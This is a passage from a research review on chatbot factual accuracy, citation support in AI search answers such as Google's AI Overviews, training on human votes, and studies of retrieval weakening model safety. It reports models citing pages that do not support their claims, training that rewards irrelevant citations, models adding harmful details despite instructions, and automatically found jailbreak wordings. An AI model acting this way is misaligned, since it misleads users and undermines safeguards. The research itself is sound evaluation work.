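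The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test score peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, which had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and its score had dropped, more so when the set contained more unknown facts. When the researchers removed the unknown facts and trained for just as long, the score hardly fell.

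A simple equation fits the results well:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the set is known and half unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Once it has learned the unknown half too, accuracy falls to 36.4%, slightly below where it began. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training set, though by less than half as much.

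The damage was greatest when the researchers trained only on unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model's accuracy on highly known questions was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped training at the best point. Developers would rarely train this way, and one pension figure among thousands of examples would do little harm. But if a developer stops early enough to protect the model's other knowledge, the model may not have learned the new figure.

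### Why true facts can lead to false ones

Several researchers had predicted this result before Gekhman and colleagues tested it. When a rater writes a correct answer that the model could not have produced from memory, training still rewards the model for stating it. The model may then learn to give specific answers to other questions whether or not it has any basis for them.

This explains why a model might invent answers to unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't easily explain why the model lost facts it used to get right every time. That loss looks more like new facts interfering with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later evidence for both effects. In one experiment, a model's replies to questions it could not answer imitated the replies it had learned for unknown training examples. In another, names the model had learned as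 answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. If the same happened with the pension figure, "£241.30" might appear in replies about other benefits.

The later work therefore supports the original finding and explains it in more detail. However, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that most of the experiments mixed several types of knowledge in training and tested only short questions answered from memory. The effect could be larger or smaller for a dialogue model that can search, or one that learns new facts from long documents. The form of the training text can matter, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they taught Claude models about Anthropic's constitution.

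The problem also affects ordinary training for helpfulness. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the usual combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often made models state more false facts. They traced part of this to training on new or unfamiliar text, which can include good human-written answers containing facts the model never learned.

Their remedy changes both stages. For requests that call for facts, the model trains on answers it generated before fine-tuning instead of answers written by people, which keeps the examples closer to the information it already has. Direct preference optimization then uses some pairs of replies chosen for factual accuracy and others chosen for how well they follow the request. The resulting models gave more factual replies and followed instructions as well as before. The method reduces invented facts, but it cannot supply this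 year's pension, because the model's earlier answers do not contain it.

Training only on the facts a model knows best isn't ideal either. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning works better on facts the model is likely to answer correctly. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, though, training on "maybe known" facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" facts. Most of the gain was on other facts that the model could recall only some of the time. Fine-tuning seems to help a model recall facts it partly knows more reliably, though it is a poor way to add new ones.

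### What labels can teach instead

A training example that gives the pension as £241.30 goes out of date when the rate changes. An example in which a rater searches for the rate, checks which year the page covers, and states the figure with that year can stay useful for much longer. LaMDA's raters produced such an example when they looked up Rafael Nadal's age and corrected the model's draft. Labels that teach a model to ask what the user means, or to admit that it found no current figure, can also last longer.

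So labels are best for teaching conduct that should last, with retrieval supplying the facts that change. This division is imperfect because standards of conduct change too, and a model needs a good deal of background knowledge to write a useful query or recognise a strange result. The model must also use what it retrieves, even when that conflicts with what it learned in training.

### When the page contradicts the model's memory

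Suppose the model would answer £230.25 from memory, but a search returns a page that gives £241.30. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied how models handle such conflicts. The researchers had each model answer a question from memory and write a passage supporting its answer. They then had a language model write a passage supporting a different answer, and gave the models one or both passages.

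When models were given only the contradicting passage, they usually followed it if it was coherent and convincing. Earlier experiments had made models seem less likely to follow such passages. Researchers had often created the conflict by swapping one name for another in an existing passage, which can leave text that makes little sense.

When models were given passages supporting each answer, they tended to favour the one that matched their memory. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias and found it stronger for well-known subjects. A search for the pension question can easily return one page with last year's rate and another with this year's. The old page agrees with the model's memory, so a model with this bias may choose it and even cite it as evidence.

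The models in that study date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. *Task Matters* (2025) found that repeating the passage or asking for an explanation made models rely on the passage more. This helped when the answer was supposed to come only from the passage, but hurt when the task also required the model's own knowledge.

A short calculation shows why no fixed preference for pages or memory can work. Let p be the chance that the page is right and m the chance that the model's memory is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of the two is right, then

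chance that the page is the right one = p × (1 − m) ÷ [p × (1 − m) + m × (1 − p)].

Suppose the page is right 90% of the time. In May, just after the pension rate has changed, the model's memory of it might have only a 10% chance of being right. The formula then gives the page a 99% chance of being the correct one. If the same page names the wrong capital of France, a fact on which the model's memory might be right 99.9% of the time, the formula gives the page less than a 1% chance. The model therefore needs to estimate how quickly each kind of fact changes and how old its own knowledge is.

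Even without such a conflict, a model can receive the right page and make poor use of it, as Search-R1 often did.

### Old pages and pages that are too new

Retrieval can return outdated pages because old pages stay online. DIGIT reports that a BBC review found Microsoft's Copilot referring to out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that said political parties must declare donations above £7,500, although the threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. An error like this can come from an old page or from what the model learned in training, and the user can't tell which.

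A model that always chose the newest page would still sometimes give the wrong answer. The UK government announced the £241.30 pension rate in November 2025, more than four months before it took effect. Until then, the newest pages gave the following year's rate, while the correct answer was still £230.25. The model has to identify the period a figure applies to, which may differ from the page's date.

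The state pension is probably one of the easier cases, because official pages state the rate clearly. When the consumer organisation Which? graded chatbots' answers to questions about money, the question about the value of the state pension was among the three highest-scoring. Chatbots generally did better on simple questions whose answers were easy to find online.

### The same questions every day

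Only repeated tests can show whether a chatbot keeps up with changes. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, its staff assessed repeated replies to 22 questions, some simple and others about disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

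They scored the replies on five criteria:

- factuality, including whether the reply represents the evidence correctly;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness, including whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be old;
- consistency between days and between different wordings of a question;
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

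Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer can be faithful to a current page and still be wrong for the person asking, because the page covers another part of the UK.

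Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Repeated testing matters because someone who tests a fairly reliable chatbot once will usually see a correct answer and may conclude that it has no problem. But if the chatbot has a 90% chance of being right each day, and its errors on different days are independent, it will get a whole week right only 48% of the time.

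Twenty-two questions, most of them relevant to people in the UK, are too few to estimate a general error rate. But they show that current chatbots can still give outdated answers, and that the same question can get a good answer on one day and a bad one on another.

### Before and after a fact check

Some questions have no reliable page to retrieve yet. When a fake picture starts to spread, the first pages about it may repeat the false story. Full Fact (2026) analysed how AI models answered questions about such material before and after its own fact checks appeared, and counted 39 major errors over five months.

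Publishing a fact check sometimes corrected the models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair, or about a video concerning the Green Party, answered correctly afterwards. In several other cases, models were still wrong after the fact check appeared. A fact check can only help if the search finds it and the model relies on it over its other sources.

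OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through the developer interface rather than the ChatGPT product that the public uses. The objection is reasonable because the two may search differently, so the errors are weaker evidence about ChatGPT itself. The finding that a published correction doesn't always reach a model's answers still holds.

Other tests differ on how serious the problem is. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims then circulating about topics in the news, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a test that NPR, the American public broadcaster, developed with NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search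 engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, so the later result isn't evidence that chatbots had improved since January.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the quality of the collection it searches. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims. Reasoning and web search both fell short. The researchers then built a database of summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and gave the models the most relevant summaries with each claim. The best system's macro F1, an average of its scores for the different verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. These summaries contained conclusions that human fact checkers had already reached, so the method can't give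 the same improvement on claims that nobody has checked, and people have to keep adding to the database as new claims appear.

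## How often do cited answers match their sources, and do users notice?

Dialogue models that search usually attach links to their answers so that readers can check them. But the linked page often doesn't support the sentence it is cited for, and readers often don't check.

### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four products that answered queries in prose with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each one 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, requests for simple explanations just posted on Reddit, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four raters scored how fluent and how useful each answer seemed, on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared its sentences with the cited pages.

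The answers scored well, averaging 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness. But citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed support (citation recall), and only 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (citation precision).

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
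| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Raters found YouChat's answers the most useful, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness score. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The four products' average scores in the table give the same correlation, and four products can differ in many ways besides their citations. Their usefulness scores also span less than a third of a point.

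Still, Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Engines often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, and Bing Chat did this the most. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution that were accurately cited but didn't answer the question. An engine that strays further from its sources can write a more relevant answer, but the sources support less of it.

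Recall also varied with the kind of question. It averaged 63.4% for old Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which no single page answers. These engines are now mainly of historical interest, but later audits address much the same questions about newer systems.

### A harder test for newer models

By 2026, search had made many older tests too easy. GPT-5 with search could answer about 95% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 950 opening questions for *HALLUHARD* that require long answers and specialised knowledge: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers cited only 5 to 30 times.

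After the model answers, a second language model plays the user, reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. Each conversation has three answers in all. Every question also carries an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, which gives the judge something to check:

1. A language model extracts single claims from the answer, along with the source cited for each.
2. It searches the web for evidence, and after each search decides whether it needs more, up to five rounds.
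3. A program fetches the full text of the pages it selects, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step, so

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ claims that the judge could extract and verify.

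Access to the full text matters because a search engine's short extract may omit the relevant detail. One model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it specifies that the answers should not change over time.

Coding answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for nonexistent packages, imports that would fail and calls to invented functions. The coding rate is the share of whole answers with at least one such error. To save money, Fan and colleagues tested 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the other subjects and sampled five claims per answer.

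| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search did best, with an average rate of about 30%, half its rate without search. That average combines rates measured per claim with rates measured per whole answer. Excluding coding, search cut Opus's rate from 71.5% to 30.6%. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law, and Opus did slightly worse with it in coding.

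The rates without search may overstate how often the model's statements are false. A model that can't search has to name its sources from memory, so it may state a fact correctly but cite a document that doesn't contain it. The judge would count that as a hallucination.

#### Real sources, wrong content

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. One claim can fail in both ways.

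| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references but was much less effective against claims that the cited source does not support. Those claims are also harder for users to catch, because a user can find out that a paper is invented by searching for its title, but has to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't contain the claim.

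Fan and colleagues think access to documents is part of the problem, because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to read. This probably explains part of why Claude's rate was lower.

#### Errors that carry over

In the subjects where models had to cite sources, hallucinations became more common in later answers. The model processes the whole conversation each time, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In coding, hallucinations became less common as the conversation went on. Coding conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to a single function or bug, which gave the model less opportunity to hallucinate.

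In a separate test of 350 short questions, models were fairly likely to decline when asked about invented artworks and research papers, but gave more false answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure paper to make a guess worthwhile. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary tests reward guessing.

#### How far to trust the rates

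Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims by hand. The judge matched their agreed verdicts on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. Since roughly one content verdict in eight is disputable, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 30% and 60% is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

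Newer models have since replaced both models in the table and may well do better. Without search or extended reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning does not reliably lower the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims, which creates more chances for error.

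### Google's AI Overviews

HalluHard uses deliberately hard questions and a simulated user who asks the follow-ups. Audits of products show what people encounter in ordinary use. The most widely seen product is probably Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which reach more than two billion users.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and entered them into Google. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages.

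| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it flies past) |
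| Not mentioned | 7.0% | A ticket site called AXS sells tickets for Coachella |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of claims. Some claims in the "not mentioned" group may have had support that the researchers couldn't see, because their program did not read social media posts and videos. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram accounted for nearly 13% of the citations.

A September 2026 audit of the same product found much worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, into Google, which returned an overview for 96.4% of them. HallOumi, a classifier that judges whether a document supports a statement, accepted only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. HallOumi is stricter than people, and after correcting for this the researchers estimate that 56.7% had support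 (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Of the overviews for high-risk questions, where a mistake could do the most harm, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

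In a Columbia University study of how AI search tools cite news, every tool except Microsoft's Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline to answer (Fortune, 2025). Copilot declined more questions than it answered, which avoids false citations but makes it much less helpful.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed queries to four engines, 2023 | Sentences, cited or not | 48.5% |
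| Fan and colleagues | Hard questions to Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Claims, or whole answers in coding | 30.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending Google searches | Claims | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions to Google | Statements with citations | 43.3% (corrected) |

The last two audits tested the same product within six months of each other, but they used very different questions, which may explain part of the gap between 11% and 43%. More than a third of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked answered searches about sport, and only 74 of 7,583 answered searches about health. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. Difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because support in their data fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

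The two teams also had different standards of support. Xu and colleagues checked each claim against every page the overview cited, wherever the link appeared. They accepted claims that a page supported only in broader terms; if they had not, the unsupported share would have been 15.4%. Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages cited for the particular statement, which is close to what a user does by clicking the nearest link.

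The automated checker HallOumi was stricter than people, accepting 54 of 100 sampled statements where people accepted 67. Grok, the other checker, made only two mistakes on another sample of 100 verdicts, both too generous. Its much better record is a reason to trust the lower figure more as a measure of what Xu and colleagues set out to count.

The support rate also depends on how uncited statements are counted. Liu and colleagues count an uncited factual sentence as a failure, while Agnoli and colleagues report such statements separately. If we add them to the denominator and keep the corrected estimate, support in the health audit drops from 56.7% to about 40%.

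Finally, a rate for claims looks very different from a rate for answers. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim would be

1 − 0.89¹³ = 78%.

Unsupported claims probably cluster in the same overviews, so the real share of overviews with at least one should be lower. The AI start-up Oumi found that about half of the AI Overviews it tested contained facts that the cited sources did not support. That result is therefore consistent with the figure of one unsupported claim in nine.

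### Correct answers with poor links

Oumi ran its test for *The New York Times*, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the results of two rounds, one before and one after Google upgraded the underlying model.

| Model behind AI Overviews | Correct answers | Correct answers that the links did not verify |
|---|---|---|
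| Gemini 2 | 85% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 | 91% | 56% |

When the overviews were upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, their accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the cited pages supported fell from 63% to 44%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

A Google spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the test had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for. The last point is fair, since most people do not type test questions into Google. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, which could account for a good part of the 9% of answers marked wrong with Gemini 3. The grader, HallOumi,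 is known to be strict, so 56% may be too high, but strictness doesn't easily explain why the share rose between the two rounds.

In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. These grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of supported statements. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

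One reason may be that the two scores measure different faults. A citation check can only examine what an answer states, but 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for omissions. Agnoli and colleagues suggest other reasons. Gemini may answer mostly from memory, or write the answer first and then look for pages that seem to match, as GopherCite could do with its quotations. The cited pages may also be out of date. The audit can't tell which of these reasons apply, because that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search. Whatever the reason, users could not have picked out the better health answers by checking whether they had citations.

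### What voters reward

Users may not notice bad citations because few of them check. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI Overview rarely compared it with its sources. They also cite a study in which people trusted a model's answers more when the answers included citations.

The best evidence on what people prefer comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They ran a public website where visitors could ask anything, see answers from two unnamed models with web search, and vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the requests were for simple facts. The rest included requests for recommendations, analysis and explanations.

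To find out which features went with winning, the researchers fitted a model of the form

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))),

where s is the difference in general strength between the two models, each d is the difference between the answers on some feature, put on a common scale, and each w shows how strongly that feature goes with votes. If w is zero, the feature makes no difference. Longer answers did better (0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209).

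Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model read the cited pages in about 800 conversations and classify each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Having more supporting citations was associated with winning votes, with a weight of 0.285, and so was having more irrelevant ones, with a weight of 0.273. Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations goes with a 57.1% chance of winning, compared with 56.8% for irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes.

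Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. An answer that covers more material may win votes for its content and also contain more citations of every kind. Some of the irrelevant citations were on a related topic or differed slightly from the claim, so a reader might reasonably accept them at a glance. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, so voters were not choosing at random.

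A side experiment suggests that users also value what a search finds, even when they can't see the links. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chat site, with citations hidden. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the one with search for factual questions. Votes therefore provide some information about the quality of the content, but much less about whether a link supports it.

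### Readers who wanted fewer citations

Researchers seem to have different preferences when reading about research. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two sets of votes on answers to scientific questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. The SciArena set has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and the ResearchQA set has 169 from a pool of 31 people who had PhDs or were studying for them. Voters in both could look at the cited sources.

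Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured by entropy:

variety = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of the answer's citations that go to one source. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and four citations to the same paper score 0. The analysis also allowed for the length of the answers and for how much of their content was unique. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer grows by one standard deviation.

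| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 points |

A mismatch here is a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Readers can spot either without opening a source. The penalty shows that they noticed careless references, but not whether they noticed claims the sources did not support. The result is also based on only 169 comparisons.

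These results and Search Arena's may both be right. Scientists with the sources at hand may find a heavily cited answer tiring to read, while casual visitors may take the citations as a sign of care. Answers with more citations also tend to cite a wider variety of sources, so some of the apparent preference for more citations in Search Arena could be a preference for more sources. Hou and colleagues also found only correlations, and neither analysis measured how votes would change if only the citations changed.

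Hou and colleagues had four language models stand in for human voters and choose between pairs of answers, without access to the cited sources. When one answer's references were given false past years, false future years or scrambled titles, all four models became less likely to choose it, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Shuffling the web addresses, so that titles no longer led to the right papers, lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, even though this is the most serious of the four faults for a reader who clicks the links.

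### Training on votes

Developers often use votes like these to train reward models, and reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a habit, as it can with flattery. Suppose the Search Arena weights reflected what voters actually respond to, and a reward model learned them exactly. Take two versions of a reply that differ by one unit of irrelevant citations, and a model that starts out writing each version half the time. With Sparrow's penalty of 0.2 for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained model would include the irrelevant citations 80% of the time. It would include supporting citations 81% of the time. Training would teach the model to add citations, with almost no pressure to choose supporting ones. Since irrelevant pages are usually easier to find, training would do little to make the model keep looking for supporting ones.

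Scoring support separately can change this. If a checker read the page and took 0.5 off the reward for those irrelevant citations, the ideal model would include them only 24% of the time. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge support separately, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded support. The experiment with shuffled addresses suggests that a checker must open the links, because a model that sees only the reference list judges how plausible the list looks.

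Hou and colleagues recommend giving human voters written criteria for judging citations, along with tools that show the relevant passage. They also recommend giving model judges access to the documents. These measures make each vote slower and more expensive. A developer could check a small number of answers this way and use ordinary votes for qualities readers can judge directly, such as clarity.

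Votes can also be used to train a model to recognize which statements readers want a source for. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People most often chose medical statements, which suggests that the uncited overviews on risky health questions lacked sources where readers especially want them. The best of 11 language models made the same choice as people only 62.7% of the time. Models were less likely than people to pick sentences containing numbers or personal names, and most too often picked the kind of sentence that Wikipedia's editors tag "citation needed", probably because their training data contained so many.

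Training five models on about half of these choices with direct preference optimization brought three of them closer to people's preferences on the rest, with relative gains of 9% to 12%. The other two, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, got slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from differences between readers.

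## Does retrieval make a dialogue model less safe?

Retrieval gives a model text that its developers did not write and may not have checked. Sparrow was an early sign that this could make replies less safe. It kept breaking its rules on stereotypes, medical advice and legal advice, and its developers partly blamed search. They had not blocked forums, where stereotyped opinions are easy to find, so a reply could be faithful to its source and still unsafe.

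Later researchers tested the effect directly by asking models the same harmful questions with and without retrieved text.

### Unsafe replies from harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text.) For each question, a search program picked the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the researchers told the model to answer only from these. They judged the replies with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

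Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe replies when they had the documents. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the risk categories they fell into rose from 7 of 16 to all 16. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

Harmful documents caused only a small part of the increase. An and colleagues had two models check the paragraphs and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe by this standard.

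| Model | Unsafe replies, no documents | Unsafe replies, safe documents | Unsafe replies, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%,

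so about four in five of its unsafe replies came from sets of documents that the checkers considered safe. The last column of the table also reflects the subject of the questions, because most of the unsafe documents were about malware.

Retrieval changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety little. Zephyr was already so unsafe without retrieval that adding documents made little difference unless the documents themselves were harmful. Gemma-7B seemed slightly safer with safe documents, but An and colleagues found that it was simply bad at using them. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it was right only 42.5% of the time and declined to answer 22.2% of the time.

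Some of these unsafe replies are less alarming than others, because the 16 categories include tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. An and colleagues note that answering legal questions may be acceptable for a system that searches statutes.

### Why a harmless page might have this effect

An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe replies based on safe documents and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model used the information for a harmful purpose. For example, it wrote a speech promoting climate change denial using a document about why people deny climate change and how to answer them. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

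Researchers suspect that the cause is a gap in safety training, which mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests that arrive without documents. A model with retrieval must instead find the relevant parts of several texts and summarise them. Safety training did not cover that task, so the tendency to refuse may not carry over to it. Relevant documents may also make the topic look acceptable, and once the model starts answering, it draws on whatever it learned in training to give a helpful response.

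This is a hypothesis, but some of the paper's other results fit it. A single document noticeably changed a model's behaviour, and more documents increased the effect. Llama-3-8B also kept closely to its documents on ordinary questions. Given five irrelevant paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly, so it was hardly using its memory. Its use of memory in harmful replies was therefore not just a general tendency to ignore the documents.

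Retrieval can also make some attacks fail. An and colleagues used automated methods to find wordings that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when it had no documents. Most of these wordings failed once the model had documents to read. Safety tests done without retrieval can therefore miss weaknesses that retrieval introduces and find others that it removes.

### Separating the possible causes

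Retrieved documents could make replies less safe because they contain the harmful information, because they raise a dangerous topic, or just because they make the input longer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested these explanations separately. They used 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer, and asked each one under four conditions:

- with no documents;
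- with one document that contained the answer;
- with documents, usually three, on the same topic but without the answer;
- with random harmless documents, also usually three.

They gave the models the documents directly, because a poor search could have made a model look safe by missing the dangerous page. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often three of them conveyed the harmful answer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged this by comparing each reply with a reference answer.

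| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Documents on the topic | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A reply can convey the answer as a piece of history or surround it with warnings, so these rates don't measure harm. To measure harm, Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three safety classifiers and counted a reply as unsafe if at least two flagged it, which gave lower rates. In all five models, harm was most common when a document contained the answer. Documents that were on the topic but didn't contain the answer raised harm clearly in Qwen and slightly in Phi. In Llama, Gemma and Ministral, harm stayed near its level without documents or fell below it.

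Every model gave its safest replies with random documents, so longer input alone does not explain the problem. In many of these replies, though, the model declined only because the documents lacked the information, so it may answer once a search finds the right page.

Qwen's replies to one dangerous question illustrate its weakness. With no documents, it refused to answer. With documents on the topic, it replied that they did not contain the answer, then gave one based on what it had learned in training, much as An and colleagues had seen in other models. With random documents, it replied only that they did not contain the answer.

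### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that a model that is safe without documents may not be safe with them, though the safest models without retrieval tended to be the safest with it. Qwen was an exception, ranking third of the five without documents and last when the documents contained the answer or were on the topic. Both sets of documents came from Wikipedia, so even a fairly reputable collection can supply harmful information.

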